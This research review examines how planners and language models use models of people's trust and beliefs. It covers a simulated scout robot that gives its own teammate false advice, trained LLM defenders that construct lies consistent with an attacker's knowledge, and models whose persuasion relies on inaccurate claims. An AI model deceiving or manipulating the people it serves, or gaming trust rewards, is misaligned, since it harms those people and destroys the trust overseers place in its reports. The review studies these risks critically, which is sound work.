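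An honest robot would not get there under these settings. The danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even a robot that knew the exact danger at every site would predict the threat correctly only 75 percent of the time on average. With failures counting double, trust in such a robot settles at 0.60. If the robot always recommends the opposite of its best guess, trust settles at 0.14. A contrary soldier therefore takes the action the scan favors 60 percent of the time with an honest robot and 86 percent of the time with one that gives false advice, however long the mission lasts.

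Guo and colleagues warn that manipulation may look good in the short term but could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. That is plausible for real soldiers, but their model doesn't support it. The simulated soldier never stops listening, asks for a different robot or works out what the robot is doing, so false advice has no long-run penalty.

### What the simulations found

In the first of two experiments, Guo and colleagues computed the robot's best recommendation at each site for every combination of good and bad experiences. Under reverse psychology, the best recommendation switched from true to false when trust fell to about one half. At every site but the last, the switch came slightly above one half, so the robot would start giving false advice while the soldier was still a little more likely to follow it than not. High and low trust are both useful to the robot, but it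 can reach low trust sooner from the middle because failures move trust faster than successes do.

Under disuse, the robot never gave false advice, partly because it had the better information. When the researchers set the planner to treat the soldier's intelligence report as the more accurate estimate, low trust became more valuable than high trust, because the team did better when the soldier ignored the robot.

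The second experiment ran 10,000 simulated missions in each condition and varied the robot's assumption about the soldier separately from the soldier's actual behavior. The results below are for an accurate robot and a soldier whose trust starts at 0.33. In the last two columns, the robot also receives a reward for gaining trust.

| Robot assumes | Soldier's behavior | Cost | Final trust | Cost with trust reward | Final trust with trust reward |
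|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | 768 | 0.22 | 833 | 0.35 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | 809 | 0.22 | 763 | 0.35 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | 878 | 0.48 | 877 | 0.48 |
| Disuse | Disuse | 711 | 0.48 | 713 | 0.48 |

With a contrary soldier, the team scored 768 points when the robot gave false advice and 878 when it was honest, where lower is better. An unprotected encounter with a threat adds 100 points for injury, so the 110-point difference is equivalent to about one serious injury per mission. The team with the false advice also did better than a team whose contrary soldier started out trusting the robot, which averaged 798.

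With a soldier who merely ignored the robot, the same strategy raised the team's cost by 98 points (809 against 711). A designer who wanted only to minimize cost would therefore need to be at least 47 percent sure that a distrustful soldier was the contrary kind before building that assumption into the robot. When the assumption was wrong, a more accurate scan raised the cost slightly, from 803 to 809, presumably because the robot picked the wrong recommendation more dependably.

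The difference between the two robots' costs depended heavily on the soldier's starting trust. When that trust was 0.67 and the soldier was contrary, the difference was only three points. The incentive to give false advice is strong mainly with people who already distrust the machine, who are the people a designer would most want to win over.

### Paying the robot to gain trust

The 2021 remedy adds a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its recommendation matches what the soldier finds at the site. The bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last. With time weighted at 0.2 and trust at 0.33, false advice about a certain threat saves about 16 points at a single site. The bonus therefore outweighs the saving at the start of the mission but is smaller than it by the fifth site.

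The bonus had mixed results. With a contrary soldier, it raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35, barely above where it started, and raised the cost by 65 points. The robot still gave false advice at the last site when trust was low. When the robot was wrong about the soldier, the bonus cut the cost from 809 to 763, but a robot that assumed disuse and had no bonus did even better and ended with more trust. When the soldier started with high trust, the bonus barely raised the cost.

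Guo and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by hand, and nothing in the method limited how much performance the team might lose. In 2023, with funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Guo and colleagues proposed a bonus that comes with such a limit. It gives every state of trust *s* a score Φ(*s*), called a potential, and pays the robot for the change at each step:

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

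Here γ is again the discount on later points, 0.9 in this simulation. When these payments are added up over a mission of *N* sites, each with its discount, everything in the middle cancels and the total is

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The robot can't change the starting state, so over a whole mission the bonus depends only on the final level of trust. This means the robot can't earn a larger bonus by ruining trust and then rebuilding it.

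The paper's Theorem 1 uses this to limit the loss. Call the plan that is best for the task alone the old plan, and the plan that is best for task and bonus together the new plan. The new plan may earn fewer task points than the old one, but since it has the best combined total, it must make up any shortfall with a larger bonus. The shortfall therefore can't exceed the difference between the two bonuses:

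task points lost ≤ γᴺ × (expected final Φ under the new plan − expected final Φ under the old plan)

A designer first chooses ε, the most points the team may lose, and then scales Φ so that the right-hand side stays within ε. Guo and colleagues made Φ proportional to the count of good experiences, which gives a simple formula for the scaling.

For a mission of 15 sites, the formula gives the robot about 0.29 × ε more points for a correct recommendation than for a wrong one at the first site. If ε is 30, the difference is 8.7 points. Leaving aside the effects on later sites, honest advice about a threat that is certain to be present then becomes worthwhile when trust is above 0.41, rather than 0.5. If ε is 300, the difference is 87 points, more than the robot could save by giving false advice at any level of trust.

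The 2023 simulation shows the same pattern. At the first site, the robot estimated the danger at 6 percent, so the honest advice was to leave the gear off. With ε at 0, the robot switched to falsely recommending the gear at a trust level of about one half. With ε at 30, it was honest in more states, and with ε at 300, it was honest in most of them. The loss stayed within the bound each time.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss as minimal, but the theorem supports that only when ε is small. If the mission has 15 sites and penalties are about the same as in 2021, the total discounted penalty for a mission with a contrary soldier is between 400 and 470 points, so a limit of 300 on the loss rules out very little. The setting that reliably stopped the false advice also had the weakest guarantee, though the actual loss may have been well below the limit.

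The researchers also noticed that with a large ε, the combined reward was higher for missions that started with low trust. They suggest that such missions offer more room to earn the bonus. More exactly, the bonus subtracts the starting potential in full but discounts the final one, so every good experience the soldier has before the mission lowers the total. This does no harm within one mission, because the robot can't choose its starting point. But a designer who used the combined score to decide which soldiers to assign the robot to would favor those who trust it least.

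### Where trust can be won without being right

In this simulation, the robot gains trust only when its recommendation matches what the soldier then finds. Rewarding trust therefore rewards accuracy, which pushes the robot toward honest advice. Outside the simulation, people also trust machines for other reasons, and the same reward would encourage a robot to gain trust in those ways too.

When people judge advice by how things turned out, the advice that most often looks right can be the worse advice. In the worked example with time weighted at 0.1, suppose the danger is 30 percent. Wearing the gear is the better choice, with an average penalty of 26.8 compared with 33.6 for going without. Yet seven times out of ten there is no threat, the soldier has wasted time, and trust in the robot falls. A reward for trust would therefore push the robot to recommend going in unprotected. With the simulation's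 own weights, this conflict almost disappears because the gear becomes worthwhile only when the danger reaches 47 percent.

Later simulations from the same group show the conflict more clearly. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, paired an extremely cautious simulated person with an equally cautious robot. Trust was generally low even though their values matched, because the robot planned for expected results and the person judged it by actual ones.

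Agreement is another way to win trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) gave students a version of the drone task described earlier, with 40 sites in each of three missions. A program recommended either going straight in or sending an armored vehicle first. One version of the program learned how much each student cared about safety compared with speed and set its own priorities to match. The second version also learned the student's priorities but used them only to predict the student's trust and behavior. The third didn't learn them.

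In one experiment, the programs started with no information about what students usually prefer. The 24 participants trusted the version that adopted their priorities more than the other two, with average trust of 0.65 compared with 0.42 and 0.45. On average, they followed 35.6 of its 40 recommendations, compared with 28.2 and 28.7 for the others. They also thought they had performed better with it, but the differences in their actual performance, scored by their own stated priorities, were not statistically significant (51.6 with this version, 45.9 and 49.1 with the others).

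In the 2024 chapter, which analyzes the same experiment, Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. Participants acted much the same way with all three programs, and only one program tended to recommend what they were going to do anyway. If Bhat and colleagues are right, much of the extra trust came from the program agreeing with the participants.

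People can reasonably differ on how to weigh safety against speed, and a program that respects a person's priorities arguably deserves more trust, so it would be unfair to call this program a flatterer. The other two versions gave equal weight to both, which suited few of the students. In the other experiment, with 30 people, all three programs started with a good estimate of what students prefer, and average trust was almost the same for all of them (0.71 to 0.73). The first experiment had only 24 people and could have missed a real gain in performance, but it shows that trust can rise by half without a detectable improvement in results. A robot rewarded for trust would learn to agree with people, and the reward would not distinguish between agreeing about priorities and agreeing about whether a building is safe.

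Denial also works, at least for a while, as it did for the delivery robot that Mangalindan and colleagues tested. Some forms of deception can raise one kind of trust while lowering another, so their effect depends on which kind a designer measures. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a robot that simply handed something over with one that used playful tricks like those of Turkish ice-cream vendors. The tricks lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability, ethics, transparency and benevolence, but slightly raised their ratings of its competence and made the exchange much more enjoyable. A trust reward would therefore discourage the tricks if it were based on reliability but encourage them if it were based on competence alone.

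The 2023 method could reduce some of these problems. Guo and colleagues point out that the potential can reward movement toward a chosen level of trust instead of ever higher trust. If a designer set that level to match the robot's measured accuracy, the robot would gain nothing by winning more trust than it deserved. They didn't simulate this version. It would also require someone to know how accurate the robot is where soldiers will use it, and it wouldn't prevent the robot from reaching the chosen level by improper means, such as false advice.

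### No soldier took part

Neither Guo paper tested its robot on people. The results show what a planner will do if people behave as the model assumes, and the most important assumption has the least evidence behind it.

The closest human data comes from earlier work on the scout scenario that the simulation borrowed. In an Army-sponsored study, *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) had 105 people search buildings online with a simulated robot whose faulty camera couldn't detect gunmen. The simulation defines trust as the probability of following advice, but these participants' trust was weakly correlated with following the robot's advice (−0.01, 0.24 and 0.28 over three missions). Trust was more closely related to how often people made the correct decision (0.26, 0.35 and 0.54). The people who trusted the robot most were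 those who ignored its mistaken advice and then followed its next recommendation. A model that represents trust as a single number and treats ignoring the robot as a sign of distrust would be wrong about them.

The data also can't distinguish distrustful soldiers who ignore the robot's advice from those who defy it, because with only two options they will often make the same choice. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the recommendation at random while keeping everything else the soldiers know the same. Soldiers who defy the robot would then choose the opposite of whatever it recommended, while those who ignore it would make the same choice regardless.

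The robot in this experiment told participants more than the simulated robot told its soldier. Some versions reported sensor readings, and one gave a confidence level, such as 78 percent. Gurney and colleagues suggest giving people who are slow to trust a fuller explanation with the recommendation. The simulated robot could only recommend gear or no gear, so false advice was the best it could do with a contrary soldier. A soldier who can see the sensor readings doesn't have to rely on trust or distrust of the robot.

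The same group ran the first follow-up test with people, the study of 45 people and a drone described earlier. Bhat and colleagues had the drone plan with the reverse-psychology model and a reward for gaining trust. Every participant's drone had this reward, so the study can't show whether the reward prevented any false advice, or whether the drone would have given any without it.

The group then gave up the reverse-psychology model. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) use a disuse model in which a person who ignores the advice usually picks the option they expect to be better. They write that this removes the problem of manipulation as long as the robot and the person share values, so the robot no longer needs a reward for trust. This is mathematically sensible, for the reason shown in the worked example, but it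 removes the problem by leaving contrary people out of the model. Their experiment, with 12 engineering students, compared the same three ways of handling a person's priorities and did not look for contrary behavior.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), a civilian study, comes closer to testing the mechanism. Participants answered questions such as which of two art periods a painting came from, and rated their confidence. They then saw advice with its own confidence rating and could revise their answer. They changed it only about half the time, although the advice was right 78 to 90 percent of the time and people on their own were right 64 to 73 percent of the time.

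The researchers used several thousand of these answers to train a model of how people respond to advice. A program then adjusted the advice's stated confidence to maximize the accuracy the model predicted for people's final answers. The program could not change which answer the advice favored, so it overstated the confidence. In a new test with 50 Americans on each of four tasks, half saw the exaggerated confidence, and their accuracy rose more than that of the other half. Among British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggeration. The improvement was statistically significant across both countries.

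Like the scout simulation, this system combines a reward based only on the result, a model of how people use advice, and a planner that can choose what people hear. The distortion is milder because the advice still pointed to the answer the system considered more likely. It also led people to rely on the advice more, which they could have justified themselves because the advice was better than their own guesses. But when the advice was wrong, the exaggeration pushed people harder toward the wrong answer.

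Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their system can mislead the user and say that the method isn't ready for practical use. Their experiment also favored exaggeration, because participants never learned which answers were correct and so couldn't notice that the advice was less reliable than it was made to seem. A soldier who follows a scout robot's advice learns whether it was right when they reach the door.

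## Modeling opponents: DARPA's Kallisti program

The soldier and the robot in the scout simulation were on the same side, but DARPA has since sought software that models adversaries. It first described the idea in *Theory of Mind*, a short notice dated December 9, 2024. The agency wanted to help national security officials "optimize strategies for deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries". DARPA said an adversary's actions depend on its awareness of the situation, its ideas of risk and reward, and its overall strategy. Software that estimated all of these could let officials simulate many possible moves before making one.

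DARPA had tried something similar in an earlier program, RAID, which aimed to build software that could infer and anticipate an enemy's perceptions, intentions and actions.

By January 2025 the new program had a name, Kallisti, and DARPA invited possible contractors to a meeting in DARPA's *Kallisti Proposers Day Announcement* (2025). The formal request for proposals, DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), followed on February 6. The wording changed each time:

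| Date | What DARPA wanted to build | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2024 | An "algorithmic theory of mind" for adversaries | Deterring or incentivizing adversaries without unwanted escalation |
| January 24, 2025 | A model of "adversarial platform situational awareness" | More options for incentives without unwanted escalation |
| February 6, 2025 | An "algorithmic theory of mind", including beliefs, risks and rewards, and strategies | "Deterrence and compellence" |
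| February 26, 2025 | The same as on February 6 | No use beyond exploring courses of action |

On the evening of February 25, DARPA's public summary included the words "deterrence" (getting an opponent not to act) and "compellence" (getting an opponent to do something). DARPA had removed both by the next morning and gave no public reason. The description of the method stayed the same, so the deletion is weak evidence of a change of plan.

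The word "platform" could matter more, because in military usage it usually means a ship, aircraft or vehicle. If DARPA meant it that way, the software would estimate what a crew and its sensors can perceive, which is a much smaller problem than estimating what a government believes. The February summary no longer uses the word and doesn't clarify what DARPA meant by it.

DARPA also wanted to break an adversary's strategy down into "relevant basis vectors". In mathematics, these are a few fixed components that can be mixed in different amounts to produce many results:

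strategy ≈ w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + w₃ × component 3

In a hypothetical example, the components might be protecting shipping, testing a neighbor's resolve and impressing an audience at home. If the weight on testing the neighbor rose from 0.1 to 0.4 over a few months, analysts would have an early sign that the strategy was shifting. This method works only if the real strategy is a mixture of the chosen components.

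### What has become public since

DARPA planned Kallisti as a 30-month program in sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months, and contractors had to meet its targets in one sprint to enter the next. It put further details in an addendum of controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but is restricted by the government. *Wanted* (Keller, 2025), a trade-press report, lists February 14, eight days after the solicitation, as the deadline for companies to request the addendum. Proposals were due on April 4, and DARPA expected to make several awards.

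No award, contractor or research paper that names Kallisti seems to have become public since DARPA's solicitation. A commercial site's copy of the solicitation shows no award date, though such sites can miss awards. DARPA may never have funded the program. If it did, and work began six months after the proposal deadline, the first sprint ended in October 2026 and the program will run until about April 2028.

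DARPA still appears to be interested in the subject. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists "theory of mind for agent behavior modeling" among the projects in a DARPA budget line, but does not name Kallisti. DARPA has also asked for proposals for a program called DISCORD, which would use game theory and theories of behavior to generate tactical options for commanders. No public document connects DISCORD to Kallisti, though in Greek myth "kallisti" ("to the fairest") is the inscription on the apple of discord.

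### One estimate, two objectives

*ASIST*, DARPA's page on its teamwork program, describes theory of mind in a way that is almost the same as Kallisti's aim, but with teammates in place of adversaries. None of Kallisti's public notices mentions ASIST, so the case for a connection rests on the similarity of their methods.

A machine that chooses a message needs an estimate and an objective. Call *b* the estimated probability that the other party knows a certain fact, and *U* the value the machine's designer assigns to each outcome. The machine picks the message *m* with the highest value of

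b × U(m, knows) + (1 − b) × U(m, doesn't know)

In the earlier example from the rescue game, a player skipped two rooms that gave a single beep, and Bayes' rule gave a 0.88 probability that she knew what the beep meant. That calculation used her behavior and assumptions about how informed and uninformed players act, but not *U*.

Suppose she is a teammate. The program can remind her what the beep means, which is worth 10 points if she doesn't know and costs 1 point as an interruption either way. (These values are made up.) The reminder is worth sending:

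0.12 × 10 − 1 = 0.20

Now suppose she plays for a rival team, and the program can tell her falsely that a single beep marks a critical victim. If she doesn't know better, she wastes time and the program's team gains 10 points. If she does, she sees through the trick and the team loses 1 point. The lie is worth sending too:

0.12 × 10 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.32

If she then skipped a third room, the estimate would rise to 0.95 and neither message would be worth sending. The program could have both messages available in both games and use the same code to infer what she knows, so changing *U* alone would be enough to make it send the lie instead of the reminder.

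Whether a system uses its model of someone to inform or exploit them does not have to depend on which side they are on. Suppose a country is holding a military exercise and estimates that its rival is 88 percent likely to know that it is only an exercise. A misunderstanding could start a war, so even a 12 percent chance of one makes an honest announcement sensible. The announcement would use theory of mind to inform an adversary, which fits DARPA's stated aim of preventing unwanted escalation. The simulated scout robot, by contrast, exploited its own teammate's distrust.

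Deterrence isn't necessarily manipulation either. A credible threat is coercive, but it works by giving the opponent a true reason to hold back that they can weigh. Officials would be manipulating the opponent if they used the model to find the most effective false impression. Kallisti's public notices don't mention deception.

### Opponents who hide what they know

The formula for choosing a message applies to anyone, but numbers for teammates do not carry over to opponents. The beep example assumed that informed players skip 80 percent of single-beep rooms and uninformed players skip 30 percent. A rival who knows the signal could enter these rooms on purpose to look ignorant. After two visits, the program's estimated probability that she knows the signal would fall from 0.5 to 0.08. The program would then calculate that lying to her would gain about 9 points, when it would actually lose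 1.

A rival who bluffs loses the time she spends in those rooms, so she would bluff only if misleading the program mattered more to her than that time. A designer can also allow for bluffs by lowering the assumed 80 percent. But if informed rivals always act like uninformed ones, the estimate stays at 0.5 however long the program observes them.

Opponents also supply much less data than the ASIST players did. In *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, Army Research Laboratory researchers Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022) describe the data available for war-gaming as "dinky, dirty, dynamic, and deceptive" and call existing AI algorithms "woefully inadequate" for complex military decisions. Their judgment of the algorithms is now out of date, but a stronger model still can't observe what an opponent has successfully hidden.

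Hung and colleagues at the laboratory built a war game in which humans and AI agents play on both friendly and hostile teams. Their proposed scenarios include a simple deception that an AI would need theory of mind to handle. They wanted to study cooperation and deception in one test-bed because a commander's decisions involve both.

A government is also harder to model than a player because a minister, a general and a ship's captain may believe different things. An estimate that "the adversary" is 88 percent likely to know a fact could mean that 88 percent of the relevant officials know it, or that there is an 88 percent chance that the one who matters does, and these two cases call for different messages.

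The estimate is also harder to check, because no one can look up what a foreign leadership believed at a given time. DARPA could test Kallisti's software on simulated adversaries, but that would only measure how well the software recovers beliefs that a programmer wrote. The method that Wu and colleagues tested struggled even with simulated players when its list of profiles included opposite goals, which a model of adversaries can hardly omit.

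The dual-use argument is right about the structure of the software but offers little evidence of how well it would work on an opponent. The argument is more worrying for teammates, because estimates are more accurate when a machine has complete logs, test scores and people who aren't trying to hide anything, and it has these mainly on its own side. If someone changed the objective of a system built for teamwork, the system could exploit its own teammates more precisely than anyone else.

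### Gurney's bridge between teamwork and conflict

Nikolos Gurney, who worked on ASIST advisors before moving to models of conflict, also separates the estimate from the objective in his 2026 paper. His model's outcome is "epistemic accuracy", or how accurately one agent represents the other's mental state. He treats this separately from behavior because people often act against what they know. For example, an operator may fully understand a machine's abilities and still override it.

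Gurney sees the separation as a technical advantage because engineers can improve the model's accuracy and choose the machine's behavior independently. He adds that conflict, coordination and cooperation all raise the same underlying question of whether one agent models the other accurately. This is the dual-use argument, although Gurney was recommending the design.

The separation is also a problem for Kallisti, because DARPA wants to model beliefs to predict behavior. If people routinely act against what they know, a correct estimate of an adversary's beliefs can still produce a wrong prediction.

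Gurney's main subject is when to model another mind at all. In his model, the program starts doing so when

λ₁ × IA + λ₂ × (1 − AT) + λ₃ × |RS − 1| > θ

IA is how much the parties' information differs, and AT is how far the program can work out the best move without modeling anyone. RS is the program's sophistication divided by its estimate of the opponent's, so the last term grows with the estimated mismatch between them. The λs are weights, and θ is the threshold.

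Gurney calls a difference in information a necessary condition, but when the terms are added together, the others can pass the threshold without it. He acknowledges that multiplying by the information term, IA, would fit the theory better, and he leaves the choice to later experiments.

A second test then determines whether to accept the program's conclusions about the opponent. Strong signals make acceptance more likely, while the complexity of the conflict makes it less likely. In an international crisis, there would therefore be good reasons to model the other side but also a reason to reject the result. That seems a sensible way to treat an estimate of what foreign leaders are thinking.

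The model handles one common mistake badly. It assumes that an agent starts by projecting its own sophistication onto its opponent and then corrects for what it observes. Say the program rates itself at 0.9, the signals put the opponent at 0.4, and the program gives its own rating 70 percent of the weight. Its estimate of the opponent is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

RS is then 1.2, but the signals alone would have made it 2.25. With complete projection, RS is exactly 1 whatever the opponent is like. Gurney interprets an RS of 1 as accurate calibration, but here it would come from ignoring the evidence. An RS of 1 would also remove one of the reasons for the program to analyze the opponent further.

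This matters for software that one country builds to model another. Gurney lists errors across cultures as a priority for later ethical work, along with dual use against adversaries and AI systems that selectively withhold social reasoning from the people they work with. He postpones all three because, he argues, ethical analysis is most productive when it rests on evidence of how systems behave. But outsiders may never get such evidence about a program whose details the government restricts.

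Nobody has tested the model yet, and its weights and thresholds have not been assigned values. It also covers only a single interaction between two agents, but Kallisti is meant to follow strategies that change over time.

### Who counts as an adversary

*DARPA seeks an algorithmic ‘Theory of Mind’ to predict, manipulate future behaviors* (2024), an opinion piece on the technology news site The Sociable, criticizes DARPA for not identifying the adversaries that Kallisti might eventually model. The criticism is correct, and the later public notices don't identify them either.

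The Sociable then cites the Defense Department's 2017 dictionary, which defines an adversary as a party known to be "potentially hostile" to one's own side and against which force might be needed. Since the dictionary doesn't define "party", the article concludes that an adversary could be anyone whom officials perceive as potentially hostile and therefore worthy of force. That stretches the definition, which makes the possible use of force a condition separate from hostility. But the definition doesn't limit the term to foreigners or governments.

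The Sociable returned to the subject in *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025), asking whether police or companies might one day use the algorithms. DARPA's public notices mention neither use. They refer to "national security scenarios" and to modeling and simulation. They don't propose collecting data on individuals, unlike Total Information Awareness, the 2002 DARPA data-mining program to which The Sociable compares Kallisti. The word "manipulate" is also The Sociable's; DARPA wrote of deterring and incentivizing.

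The worry that Kallisti could be used against domestic groups is therefore an inference from a vague term and from DARPA's history. No public document shows such a plan, and the restricted addendum might define the adversaries narrowly or broadly. Apart from any legal limits on domestic influence, whether the software could be used this way depends largely on what DARPA meant by "platform". Software that estimates what a warship's crew can see would be of little use against a protest movement, but software that could model any organized group with a strategy would mainly need new data to model one.

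## Whether modeling a mind makes a machine better at manipulating it

The worry about machine teammates is based on the assumption that a machine with a more accurate model of a person can manipulate that person more effectively. Neither Kallisti nor the scout robot tests this assumption, since DARPA has published no results from Kallisti and the scout robot's soldier was simulated with equations. Better evidence comes from experiments in which language models tried to mislead other programs or change people's minds. Knowing the target's beliefs helped a great deal in structured games but usually much less in open conversation, where the volume of information had more effect.

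### Lying to someone who knows part of the truth

In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to protect a secret by misleading whoever asked for it. In one scenario, an "attacker" program tries to find out which division, department and team a woman called Diana works in. It may already know part of the answer, such as her division. A "defender" program knows where she works but not what the attacker knows. Both have a chart of the whole organization, so the attacker can recognize an impossible answer. The defender succeeds if the attacker ends the conversation convinced of a wrong answer and has learned nothing true from it.

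Refusing to answer fails because the attacker recognizes it as a defense. A careless lie also fails, because if the attacker knows that Diana works in Operations and the defender says she is on a finance team, the attacker loses trust and breaks off contact. The defender has to work out what the attacker knows and invent an answer consistent with it.

The researchers trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. One version earned rewards for fooling the attacker, another for correctly identifying what the attacker knew at the start, and a third for both. They tested each version twice on each of 75 new scenarios. The attacker had some prior knowledge in about two thirds of the scenarios.

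| Defender | Fooled attackers with prior knowledge | Fooled all attackers | Identified the attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Rewarded for tracking beliefs | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Rewarded for both | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |

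Each reward also improved the skill it did not target. Rewarding only belief tracking tripled the defender's success against attackers with prior knowledge, and rewarding only fooling the attacker made the defender's belief tracking more accurate. A second small model showed the same pattern. The extra benefit of combining the rewards is less certain, because it was small and the researchers repeated the training only three times.

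Even the version rewarded only for tracking beliefs was instructed to mislead the attacker. The experiment therefore shows that a program already instructed to deceive gets better at it by learning to model minds, not that learning to model minds makes a program deceptive.

The most direct evidence comes from a test that involved no training, in which Xiao and colleagues added a correct statement of what the attacker knew to the untrained defender's instructions. The defender's success against attackers with prior knowledge rose from 16.7 to 59.4 percent. With the same addition, Gemini 3 Pro's success across all scenarios rose from 58.7 to 99.3 percent. Each result comes from a single run, but the differences are too large to be chance. Gemini could already construct a consistent lie but had lacked the information the lie had to be consistent with.

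Belief tracking mattered because the attacker could catch a mistake. A defender told only to give wrong answers, without modeling anyone, fooled just 4 percent of attackers with prior knowledge. The reported averages imply that it fooled nearly all the others. They also imply that training on belief tracking alone lowered a defender's success against attackers without prior knowledge from about three quarters to about half. The trained defender's questions may have looked evasive. In an early version of the task without the shared chart, the attacker couldn't check any answer, and Gemini 3 Pro fooled it every time.

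Defenders that were better at tracking an attacker's beliefs were usually better at fooling it (the correlation averaged 0.92), but there were exceptions. One attacker bluffed about what it knew, like the rival in the beep example who enters rooms to look ignorant. The defender rewarded only for fooling identified what this attacker knew less often than it had with the original attacker (35 percent of the time, compared with 49), but fooled it more often (46 percent, compared with 34).

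No people took part. The attackers were language models given written rules about when to lose trust, and more capable models were no harder to fool in this role. A human attacker might ask a colleague or wait before acting on the answer.

Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether language models should mislead anyone. They acknowledge that others could build similar scenarios with the objectives reversed, but argue that language models can easily produce misleading statements without this training. That is true of lies nobody can check, but their training tripled the success rate against a target who could check. One of their funders was the NDSEG fellowship, through which the US Defense Department supports doctoral students, so the funding is little evidence of any military plans for the method.

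Some belief-shaping methods let an agent learn from its reward whether to hide or reveal information. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) built agents for games in which players have secret roles. The agent predicts how its next few actions will change what each observer believes about its role, and it favors actions that lead to beliefs under which it scores well. An earlier method rewarded agents specifically for hiding their roles, but this one rewards only success in the game, so the agent can learn to obscure its role from opponents and make it obvious to allies. The method implements the formal dual-use argument in a working program, although the observers were also programs.

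### Persuading people without asking what they think

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader wins by choosing which true facts to reveal. There are nine facts, one for each of the three effects of three policy proposals. The target knows five of them and favors a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. Two of the missing facts would win the target over, but the other two would make another proposal look better, so a persuader who reveals everything loses.

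A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both useful ones. Choosing six facts at random works best, but it wins only 7.5 percent of the time.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the rest it had to find out by asking. The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of its games against this bot when it could see that information, but did not do significantly better than chance when the information was hidden. People won 29 percent of the games with hidden information.

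A follow-up study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model, o3, and added human targets. Some played a role with assigned preferences, and others used their own.

| Target | o3, views hidden | o3, views shown | Human persuader, views hidden | Human persuader, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
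| Person with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When views were hidden, o3 failed to persuade the bot but persuaded about half of the people, asking them less than one question per game on average. The same messages would rarely have changed the bot's choice. People volunteered what they cared about, and they sometimes accepted the option o3 favored when it suited them as well as another. In some games where people used their own preferences, o3 seems to have changed what they valued rather than what they knew.

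The jump from 43 to 94 percent in the last row is the most striking sign that giving a model someone's views makes it more persuasive with real people. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from 23 games with hidden views and 18 with the views shown. The researchers excluded more than half of the experiment's trials because the target's first choice didn't match his or her survey answers. With looser exclusions, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

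Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states. But they tested only one model, from 2025, and later models may be less reluctant to ask questions. Xiao and colleagues, for example, trained defenders that learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker knew.

### What moved opinions in political conversations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, took part in a far larger study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and the conversations averaged nine minutes. They measured persuasion in points on a 100-point scale of agreement, relative to people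 who had no persuasive conversation.

Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used nine details such as age, gender and party. This tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to effects of about nine points. No method of tailoring added more than one point.

Instructions to use facts and evidence added more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two techniques that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so some of this association could reflect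 fluency or apparent expertise.

Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second program that predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the model send that one. This made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect on participants remained a month later.

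The models tended to be less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, and 78 percent when it was given other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and produced 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 percent of them inaccurate.

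The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to fabricate information persuaded no better. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that the models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. If so, most of the false claims were not deception, because they weren't selected for the false beliefs they caused. The method can still be manipulative, because nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, and people reasonably treat a long list of facts as a strong case, which helps a system optimized for persuasion.

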